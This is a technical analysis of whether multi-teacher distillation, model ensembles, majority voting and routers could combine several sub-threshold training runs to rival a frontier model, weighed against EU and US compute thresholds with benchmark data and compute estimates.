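These results seem to contradict those of Kim and colleagues, whose student beat any single model, but the conditions differed in two ways. Busbridge and colleagues used one teacher at a time, so there were no independent errors to cancel. They also had plenty of fresh text, which lets a model keep learning in ordinary training, whereas Kim and colleagues had to repeat the same 200 million tokens.

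A teacher above the threshold, by contrast, has knowledge from a large training run that has already happened, and the student obtains part of it with a fraction of the compute. Busbridge and colleagues show that this works well up to a point, but a teacher that is too far ahead of the student can produce a worse student than a weaker teacher would. A student trained by a model above the threshold gives no evidence that many small runs can replace a large one, and the method stops working if nobody has a large model to learn from.

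In the reverse arrangement, weak-to-strong training, the teacher is weaker than the student. The student can outperform the teacher, as some did in the Apple experiments. This offers little to a developer under a threshold, because the student's advantage comes from its own greater capacity and training, which must also stay under the limit.

### Teachers below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains ten teachers with 10^24 FLOP each, as in the earlier Chinchilla example, and distils them into a student that is the same size as each teacher and learns from the same amount of text as each did. Training the teachers takes 10^25 FLOP, training the student takes 10^24, and generating the teachers' predictions on the student's text takes another 3.3 × 10^24. To pass the pooled-compute comparison, the student would have to match a model trained in a single run with the total, 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

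Beating the best single teacher is a much easier test, and most of the evidence suggests that such a student would pass it. Students beat individual teachers in speech recognition, chess and language models trained on a small amount of text. The margin would probably depend on how the teachers differ, because teachers with different specialities have more knowledge to combine than ten general models trained on the same web text. The chess results also suggest that voting may help less as the teachers get better.

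Adding more teachers of the same kind has diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues found that eight teachers reached a loss of 3.32 and estimated that an unlimited number would have reached only 3.27.

The student's size would limit it only slightly. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best size for a training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 312 billion parameters. A network of that size would have a loss of 1.866 if it could learn from unlimited text, while a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has a predicted loss of 1.864. The student therefore has almost enough capacity to learn what a model trained in the larger run would. The difficulty is that its teachers would together need to have learned that much, and the student would have to learn it from about 5 trillion tokens.

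Whether fifty teachers could know that much depends on how much text the developer has. The same formula gives about 36 trillion tokens as the best amount for the single large run. A developer with that much good text is closer to the conditions of the Apple study, where using the compute for one model worked better. A developer with only 5 trillion tokens would have to repeat them about seven times in the large run, which is closer to the conditions in which Kim and colleagues found ensembles superior. Kim and colleagues expect those conditions to become more common, since training compute grows about fourfold a year and the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent.

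They also estimate that ensembles of large models could match standard training on five times as much text, and predict that this advantage will persist with more data. Their experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than 5 trillion. Each of the eight teachers took around 10^19 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest threshold.

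## DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash: many specialist teachers, one student

In 2026, distilling several specialists into one student became a common step in training large language models. Developers train copies of one pretrained model for mathematics, code, web search and other fields, then transfer what the copies have learned into a single model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers did this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Other developers, including Microsoft with MAI-Thinking-1, fine-tuned the student on text the specialists wrote.

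Much as in Cohere's merging for Command A, the attraction is that separate teams can work on separate skills. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes others worse. DeepSeek trained its previous model on several fields together in a mixed stage of reinforcement learning, and replaced that stage entirely with MOPD for DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describe an American and a South Korean model also made this way.

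All four models are mixtures of experts, so the rule of thumb for training compute uses their active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (estimate) | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 | Seven |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | Specialists in six areas |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Two |
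| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | More than ten |

These models are about 100,000 times larger in compute than the language models that Kim and colleagues distilled, and they come close to the thresholds under discussion. Motif 3 is just under 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro just under 10^25. (The rule of thumb is too rough to settle on which side of a limit either model falls.)

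### How the student learns from its own answers

Xiaomi's version has three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tunes the base model on examples to teach it to follow instructions. It then trains the specialists, mostly by reinforcement learning on tasks from each one's field.

In the third stage, MOPD, the student answers a question, and the system passes the answer to the teacher for that question's field. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher computes the probability it would give each possible next token, without writing an answer of its own. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student writes new answers.

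"On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. If a student trained only on its teachers' text later makes a mistake that no teacher would make, it has to continue from a situation that was not in its training. On-policy distillation includes such situations, because the teacher assesses the student's own text, mistakes included.

The usual measure of disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position t it is

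D_t = Σ_v q_t(v) log( q_t(v) / p_t(v) )

where q_t(v) is the student's probability for token v, p_t(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D_t is zero if the two agree, and large if the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Training lowers its average over all the tokens in all the answers. DeepSeek's formula also gives each teacher a weight.

Suppose the question is "What is 2 − 5?" and the student answers "−4", which is two tokens, a minus sign and a digit.

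| Token written | Student's probability q | Teacher's probability p | log(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.59 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |

The last column works as a reward for each token. The minus sign gets a positive reward, so the student becomes more likely to write it, and the 4 gets a negative one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a checker would mark the whole answer wrong and penalise the correct minus sign along with the 4. This difference matters much more when an answer has thousands of tokens.

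*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with four teachers to minimise the forward KL divergence, which swaps p and q, instead of the reverse. The forward version penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely, while the reverse version mainly penalises it for writing tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. To save memory, Micius-Flash's training keeps individual probabilities for only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and combines the rest into a single total.

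### One token or the whole vocabulary

Xiaomi uses only the token that the student actually wrote. Its training signal for that token, y_t, is

A_t = log( p_t(y_t) / q_t(y_t) ) + α A_outcome

where A_outcome is a reward based on whether the finished answer was right and α sets how much that counts. This is cheap, since the teacher has to supply one number per token and the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning.

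An estimate from a single written token is also noisy. Suppose the only plausible digits in the example are 3 and 4. The student gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The exact divergence at that position is 0.75, but the single-token estimate is 1.79 if the student writes 4 and −0.81 if it writes 3. The average over many answers is correct, but any one estimate is far off. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

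Storing that many probabilities for every token and every teacher would take too much memory. DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which is much smaller, and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer is in memory at a time. Reflection also passes on the teachers' internal-layer output, and found that its full-vocabulary version took about as long to run as the single-token one. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that losing the teacher's other probabilities may do more damage with many specialists than with a single teacher.

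Reflection trained one expert for reasoning and agent tasks (long tasks that involve using tools) and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. For instruction following and long inputs, where both experts are useful, it picked one at random, with equal probability, to supervise each answer.

### Where the student matched its specialists

Xiaomi compared its student, before and after MOPD, with the best teacher on each of twelve tests. A separately trained specialist was the best teacher on seven of them.

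| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after | Student minus specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tool use with simulated customers (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
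| The same, telecom only | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| Searching the web for obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

On six of the seven tests, the student scored within two points of the specialist or slightly ahead. Differences of a few tenths could easily be chance, so "matched" describes most of these results better than "exceeded". This comparison is demanding because it measures the student against the specialist for each test, whereas the best-member comparison requires only that the student beat the strongest single model overall.

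Web search is the exception. The student closed only 2.9 points of its 9.2-point gap with the specialist, which conflicts with Xiaomi's statement that the method lets the student "perfectly master teacher expertise". The search specialist is also the only one in the comparison that Xiaomi trained by fine-tuning on examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

On the other five tests, no specialist beat the student's score from before MOPD, so the student served as its own teacher. Its score rose on three of these tests and fell on two. The largest rise was 4.1 points, on difficult prompts in a chat test, and the largest fall was 3.9 points, in creative writing.

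The small gains over the specialists may come from the outcome reward rather than from the teachers. Rewarding correct answers gives the student a direct incentive to do better than its teacher on a mathematics problem, which imitation alone does not. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) makes this point about MiMo-V2.5, a successor trained in the same way, and says the outcome reward keeps the student from being limited by any one teacher's performance. Reflection used no outside reward in this stage, and reports that its student "broadly recovers" the two experts' performance. Both observations fit the chess study's distinction between copying teachers and learning from a signal that no teacher provides.

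### When one field crowds out the others

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) examined why a student can fall short of its specialist teachers even when every answer goes to the right one. They fine-tuned SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on a mixture of mathematics, code and instruction following, and then used reinforcement learning to train one specialist in each field. Plain MOPD recovered only 35.6 percent of the specialists' improvement.

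The main cause was the length of the answers. The training loss adds up over tokens, and instructions such as "reply in three sentences" produce much shorter answers than math problems do. Instruction following made up 20.3 percent of the questions but only 0.99 percent of the tokens the student learned from. Disagreement between the teachers did not seem to be the main problem.

Gao and colleagues made three changes, which together raised the recovery to 83.4 percent. They weighted the tokens so that short answers counted for more, and during training they shifted the weights towards the fields where the student was furthest behind. They also recomputed the student's probabilities before every update, because the usual procedure makes several updates from one batch of answers, using probabilities that are out of date after the first.

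| | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three specialists, each in its own field | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| One model, reinforcement learning on all fields | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| Merging the specialists' weights (task arithmetic) | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
| Plain MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
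| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

After the repairs, the student matched the code specialist but trailed the mathematics specialist by 1.8 points and the instruction-following specialist by 1.5. Merging the specialists by adding up their task vectors, which requires no further training, did better than plain MOPD in all three fields. Most of the repaired method's lead over merging came from instruction following.

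### Is it necessary for the student to write?

On-policy training takes a lot of compute because the student has to generate new answers throughout. For agent tasks, it also has to carry out its actions in a live environment. Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, tested whether the results justify this extra work. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of three specialists. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database tasks. The other covered three kinds of multi-step task, including online shopping. They tuned each method separately and measured how much of the specialists' gains the student recovered.

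Averaged over the eight combinations of model and specialists, the results were close.

| Method | Specialists' gains recovered | Change on tests outside the specialists' fields |
|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 97.4% | −2.5 points |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers | 97.0% | −3.6 points |
| Merging the specialists' weights | 92.3% | −2.7 points |
| One model, reinforcement learning on all fields | 98.6% | −1.1 points |

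For the 8-billion-parameter model, MOPD took 383 GPU-hours on the first set of specialists and 416 on the second. Fine-tuning took 26 and 18 GPU-hours, not counting generating the specialists' answers, which is done once. Merging recovered 99 percent of the gains with the largest model and 87 percent with the smallest, which agrees with the earlier finding that larger models merge better.

Xie and colleagues also reran Gao and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning scored 25.1 with a better learning rate, and 32.1 when they also removed the teachers' wrong answers from the training text. MOPD scored 32.6 and the specialists 32.5. They chose the settings using the same tests they reported, so the scores are probably a little too high, but both methods had that advantage.

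Reflection got a different result with a much larger model. It first fine-tuned Beam's student on examples that included answers from both experts, but the student did not reach their level until Reflection also used MOPD. Fine-tuning may be less effective for long agent tasks in a model with 501 billion parameters, or Reflection might have been able to tune it better. Reflection did find the expert-written answers important for the final result, so its recipe combines the two methods.

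The choice of distillation method matters less for compute thresholds than it might seem. If several methods transfer nearly everything the specialists have learned, then the quality of the specialists limits the student, and a better method can't improve the student much.

### Teachers from another pretraining run

In all the systems above, the teachers and the student come from the same base model. A developer who wanted to pool fifty pretraining runs would need teachers from different base models. Distillation allows this in principle, since it uses only the teachers' outputs. But the reverse KL divergence compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the same tokens, so the two models need a shared vocabulary. If they split "unbelievable" into different tokens, their token positions don't match either.

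Xie and colleagues tested the easier case, in which teachers and student share a vocabulary but not a base model. They distilled specialists made from Alibaba's Qwen3 8B into a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared the results with those from distilling specialists made from the student's own base. The numbers are the percentage of the specialists' gains that the student recovered.

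| Method | First set, same base | First set, 8B teachers | Second set, same base | Second set, 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 96.9 | 77.4 | 96.8 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful answers | 94.7 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The percentages have different baselines because the larger teachers had more to pass on, but MOPD still transferred a much smaller share from them. One likely reason is that a student that learns only from its own answers rarely tries what a very different teacher would do. Fine-tuning, which directly shows the student how the teacher solves the problem, transferred almost everything. However, the student then lost 9.2 and 14.8 points on tests outside the specialists' fields, compared with 2.3 and 3.3 for MOPD.

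Xie and colleagues also repeated three published experiments in which one larger teacher taught a smaller student on-policy. The students all scored below their teachers, with 25.1 against 58.6, 78.0 against 84.3, and 54.7 against 55.6.

These results show that a model can learn from another with different pretraining, but the teachers were larger than the students. All the 8-billion-parameter specialists also came from one base, so the student learned from only one other pretraining run at a time. Pooling would require several teachers of similar strength, each with its own pretraining, and a student that surpasses them all.

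### How much of the compute is separate

The published figures for Beam allow a rough estimate of how much compute distillation takes. For each active parameter, a token in the student's answer takes about 2 FLOP to generate, 2 for the teacher to assess and 6 for the student to learn from, or 10 in total, compared with 6 for a token of pretraining. Each step uses 4,096 answers. If the average answer had 20,000 tokens and the stage lasted 300 steps, about as long as Gao and colleagues followed their student, distillation would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of Beam's pretraining compute. If every answer reached the 256,000-token limit, the share would be 2.2 percent. Both the average length and the number of steps are assumptions, but distillation would still be a small part of the total with several times as many steps.

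Training the specialists takes much more compute. Reflection generated over 100 million attempts at tasks during Beam's reinforcement learning. If each attempt ran to 20,000 tokens, generating and learning from them would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 percent of pretraining compute. The hardware gives a higher estimate. Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. If the chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed, they would have used about twice the pretraining compute. But reinforcement learning leaves chips idle during long answers and slow environments, so the true figure may well be nearer the lower estimate.

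MOPD therefore combines separate post-training, which may already use a substantial amount of compute, but not separate pretraining. All of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's teachers share one pretraining run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which counts only once. DeepSeek estimates that the model trails the frontier in reasoning by three to six months. That is a strong result for a base model near the EU threshold, but the base model and the reinforcement learning contributed at least as much to it as combining the specialists did.

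A developer under a threshold could use the method to pool more compute than anyone has so far. From a base of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it could train fifty specialists with 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning each. The total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although no specialist would exceed 10^25 even with the base included. Whether the teachers' training counts towards the student's total depends on the rule. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as reinforcement learning continued, with no sign of a plateau, so the extra compute might be useful.

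Duplicated learning would reduce the benefit here too. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved its model's mathematics and general reasoning, so fifty specialists would probably each spend some of their training learning the same general skills.

For post-training, the pooled-compute comparison sets separate specialists joined by distillation against one model trained on every field together. The two studies that include such a model got conflicting scores, and neither adjusted them for compute. Gao and colleagues' repaired student beat the jointly trained model by 2.3 points, but their plain version lost to it by 0.9. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the jointly trained model recovered slightly more of the specialists' gains than MOPD did and lost less elsewhere.

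## Mixture-of-Agents: six open models against GPT-4o

An ensemble keeps its member models separate, whereas merging, mixtures of experts and distillation all produce a single network. The members can therefore come from different developers and need no further training. Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) that six open models working together outscored GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, on a popular test.

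### Proposers and an aggregator

The system has three layers. In the first, six models (the proposers) answer the user's question separately. In the second, each of the six receives the question along with all six answers, and writes a new one. In the third, a single model, the aggregator, reads the second round of answers and writes the reply that the user sees. Each question takes 13 model calls. The prompt includes instructions to combine the answers into a better one and a warning that some may be biased or wrong.

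The six models were Qwen1.5 in two sizes (110 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 70B, WizardLM 8x22B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX. The larger Qwen was the aggregator. Wang and colleagues had noticed that a model tends to write a better answer after seeing other models' answers, even when those are worse than its own. The aggregator also does more than choose among the proposed answers, since the score was much lower when they asked the same model only to pick the best one.

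The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer from the tested system with one written by an earlier version of GPT-4 and estimates how likely the system's answer is to be preferred. Such judges favour long answers, so the main score, called the length-controlled win rate, corrects for length.

| System | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
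|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, three layers | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| Cheaper version, two layers | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| WizardLM 8x22B (best member) | 51.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen1.5 110B (aggregator, alone) | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The mixture beats its best member by almost 14 points and GPT-4o by 7.6 on the corrected score, but WizardLM alone beats both the mixture and GPT-4o on the uncorrected score. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 marks out of ten, the mixture scored 9.25, GPT-4o 9.19 and the older GPT-4 Turbo 9.31.

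### The legal reading

Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the American law firm Fenwick, took this result as a warning for regulators. Each of the six models had used less than the 10^26 FLOP at which President Biden's executive order set its reporting duties, anyone could obtain them, and together they outperformed a frontier model. Harned thought it unclear how the rules of the time would handle such a system. It consists of six separately trained models and a set of prompts that took no training at all. (How later laws treat ensembles is a separate matter.)

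The comparison with the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is weaker than it looks, because the ensemble beat GPT-4o, which was probably below that threshold too. The first model above it was probably Grok-3, which came later. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be more informative, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. No one made the pooled-compute comparison for the six models either.

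Harned's argument also depends on the ensemble being frontier-class, but AlpacaEval measures only which answers a model judge prefers. Wang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval's rankings and human preferences. That is good evidence that the benchmark reflects what people prefer, but people can also prefer a well-written wrong answer.

### Tests with right answers

Wang and colleagues ran one test with checkable answers, MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen1.5 110B scored 50.0 percent alone, 57.0 percent after reading the six models' answers, and 57.6 percent with a third layer. As before, WizardLM was the best member alone, at 54.4 percent, and the ensemble beat it, here by about 3 points. The experiment has no GPT-4o score, so it can't show whether the ensemble's lead over GPT-4o extends to mathematics.

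Small single models soon did much better. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2-Math, a specialist model with 7 billion parameters, scored 69.6 percent on MATH. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 93.6 percent on a 500-question selection from MATH in *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Any developer under a threshold can use these efficiency gains, and within about a year they had improved results far more than the ensemble did.

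The best reason not to read too much into the original result is that small models can also score high on AlpacaEval. Two fine-tuned versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 score 72.4 and 76.7 percent. The better one is 19 points above GPT-4o, but it would hardly be called a frontier-class system. Google's own instruction-tuned version of the same model gets 48 percent on the MATH selection. A model can evidently raise its AlpacaEval score a lot by learning the style that the judge scores highly.

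### One model, sampled six times

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tests whether the ensemble needs six different models. A single model sampled at an ordinary temperature also gives somewhat different answers each time, so Li and colleagues gave the same aggregator six answers from WizardLM alone, a method they called Self-MoA. With two layers, Self-MoA scored 65.7 percent on AlpacaEval and the six-model mixture scored 59.1 percent. The three-layer mixture scored 65.4 percent but took 13 model calls, compared with seven for Self-MoA.

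Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their tests, six different proposers scored 61.3 percent, and six answers from one model scored 56.7 percent. They did not name that model, but it was probably Qwen1.5 110B, which another of their tables lists as a proposer at exactly 56.7 percent. The same table lists WizardLM at 63.8 percent, higher than the six-model mixture, so they had probably sampled the wrong model.

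Li and colleagues then ran tests that have right answers, using three small models that were each strong in a different area: Qwen2 7B for exam questions (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting what short programs do (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math for math problems (MATH). They tried 13 mixtures of six answers each.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the test, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
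| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model, Qwen2 7B aggregating | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Six answers from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Even with the best mixture chosen separately for each test, mixing beat the best single model only on MMLU. Repeated sampling did at least as well as the mixtures on every test, although its gain on MATH was negligible.

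This comparison favours Self-MoA because it assumes someone knows in advance which model suits each test. Li and colleagues therefore also pooled the three tests, as if questions arrived without labels. The best single model overall, DeepSeek-Coder, averaged 54.7. Combining six of its answers raised the score to 59.7, and the two best mixtures scored 59.9 and 60.0. All 13 mixtures beat the best single model, but only those two beat combining DeepSeek-Coder's own answers, by a third of a point or less.

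Mixing models helps most when they are about equally good and differ in what they know. Across about 70 combinations per test, Li and colleagues modeled the final score using the proposers' average accuracy and the diversity of their answers. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in diversity with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. In another experiment, they first combined 30 answers from Qwen2 7B on MMLU. Including Llama 3.1 8B, which is equally good at MMLU, raised the score by about 2 percent, while including DeepSeek-Coder, which is 5 percent worse, lowered it by more than 1.5 percent.

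A developer with fifty models trained on equal budgets would easily meet the first condition but would find the second harder. Any mixture of those models should still be compared with Self-MoA, which combines repeated samples from one model. Sampling six answers from one model takes no more training compute than sampling one, so any improvement that repeated sampling can match comes from inference compute and is not evidence that pooling training runs helps. In the AlpacaEval test, a second model contributed as aggregator, since the gains shrank to between 2 and 3 points when each fine-tuned Gemma model aggregated its own answers.

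### The mathematics of voting

Where answers are short and definite, an ensemble can simply vote. Suppose three models are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three models are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. Eleven such models reach 92.2 percent, and with enough of them the vote is almost never wrong. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that this rule holds for any accuracy above one half, but that models with overlapping training data cannot be fully independent.

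To see what dependence does, count each model's vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the votes is the share of models that are right on a question, and the majority fails when that share drops below one half. If each model is right with probability p, one vote has variance p(1 − p). If any two votes have correlation r, their covariance is r p(1 − p). The sum of n votes then has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

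variance = p(1 − p) × [ r + (1 − r) / n ]

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below r times that of a single model. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit. With r = 0.3, averaging fifty models reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones.

The accuracy of the vote depends on how the correlation arises. In the simplest case, all the models give the same answer on a fraction r of the questions, and that answer is right 70 percent of the time. They answer the rest independently.

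| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 91.0% | 82.0% |

A more realistic assumption is that every question has some difficulty that affects all the models at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates that, if each model is 70 percent accurate and the correlation in the underlying difficulty is 0.3, an unlimited number of models together would get about 83 percent of questions right.

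### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. These agreement rates can't be used as r in the formula, because r depends on how often models are wrong on the same questions. They still matter for voting, which works best when wrong answers are scattered, as they were among Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts. Real models' errors tend to fall on the same wrong answer.

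The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. If the trend continues, voting will help less as the members improve, as the chess models also suggested.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same architecture. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement, and a shared architecture added 7.6. Fifty models trained by one developer under a threshold would normally have all three in common. The developer could vary the designs and the training text, but models from unrelated companies also overlap, which suggests that this would remove only part of the problem.

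*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models judging other models' work. The panel's votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, which is what the variance formula gives when r is about 0.39. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best judge, and more sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

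*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

### Routers between models

A router predicts which model will answer a question best and runs only that one, so it needs little extra inference compute. OpenAI built one into GPT-5. A router's accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one of its models answers correctly, because it can only pass on an answer from one of them.

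*LLMRouterBench* tested ten routing methods on two pools of models.

| Average score | Twenty small models, 15 tests | Thirteen flagship models, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best member | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Ceiling | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The best routers beat the best member by 3 or 4 points, closing 17 percent of the gap to the ceiling for the small models and 13 percent for the flagships. These routers had trained on questions from the same tests, which makes the task easier. OpenRouter, a commercial service with its own larger pool of models, averaged 49.7, well below GPT-5 alone.

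A simple method won in both pools. It groups the training questions into 64 clusters by content, notes which models did best in each, and sends a new question to the best model for its cluster. Using the best small model for each of the 15 tests would have scored 73.1, slightly more than the router. Current routers thus seem to distinguish subjects, such as mathematics and code, but learn little about individual questions. On questions that three or fewer of the twenty small models answered correctly, the best router picked one of those models only a quarter of the time.

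Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best router stayed 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ceiling, and the top five differed by an average of 0.22 points. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning added 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suspect that the question alone doesn't contain enough information to choose a model, and that a router may also need the beginnings of the models' answers.

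Luck also inflates the ceiling. If twenty models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one is right 99.7 percent of the time. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the small models' ceiling is 97.0 percent, although the best of them scores 59.3 percent. But luck accounts for only part of the gap. When Lu and colleagues sampled each of nine models ten times and counted the majority result, the ceiling fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which corrects for this bias, still estimates that a perfect router would make 54 percent fewer errors than the best single model.

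Four of the tests in *LLMRouterBench* appear in both pools, which allows a rough comparison between twenty small models and one much larger one.

| Test | Best small model for the test | Best router, small models | Ceiling, small models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 78.9 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.6 | 65.2 | 79.7 | 85.7 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 59.3 | 59.3 | 97.0 | 84.3 |
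| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 71.3 | 70.0 | 93.9 | 88.5 |

The router over small models scores 17 to 25 points below GPT-5 on every test. The gap would be smaller in practice, because these models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and a developer could train far larger ones under any of the thresholds. The programming result is still informative, because a program has to run correctly and guessing rarely helps. None of the twenty models wrote a working program for a fifth of the programming problems, so even a perfect router would have scored six points below GPT-5.

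An aggregator could in principle exceed that ceiling because it writes its own answer. Wang and colleagues show one case where this may have happened. On a prompt asking how to become an author, the AlpacaEval judge rated none of the six models' answers above 0.16, but it rated the aggregator's combined answer 0.33.

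## An ensemble that led ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, and the price of replacing training with inference

The Mixture-of-Agents experiments combined open models that were some way behind the frontier. In February 2026, a system that combined three of the strongest commercial models took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and produce exactly the right result within two guesses. At least two people had solved each puzzle.

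### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which Land built as an independent researcher. The system makes up to 29 separate attempts at a puzzle.

| Attempts | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Image | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Code | 9 | 2 | 0 |

For the text attempts, the model receives the grids as rows of numbers. For the image attempts, it also receives a picture of the grids, slightly distorted because exact pictures worked worse. For the code attempts, it writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then runs that program on the new grid.

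The form that works best depends on the puzzle. In one puzzle, the rule resembles a magnifying glass held over a small region, and seven of ten image attempts found it, compared with one of eight text attempts and none of eleven code attempts. In another, the solver has to follow an edge around the grid, and only code attempts succeeded. Land also found that detailed instructions on how to reason made the attempts more alike and the results worse, so he keeps the instructions in his prompts minimal.

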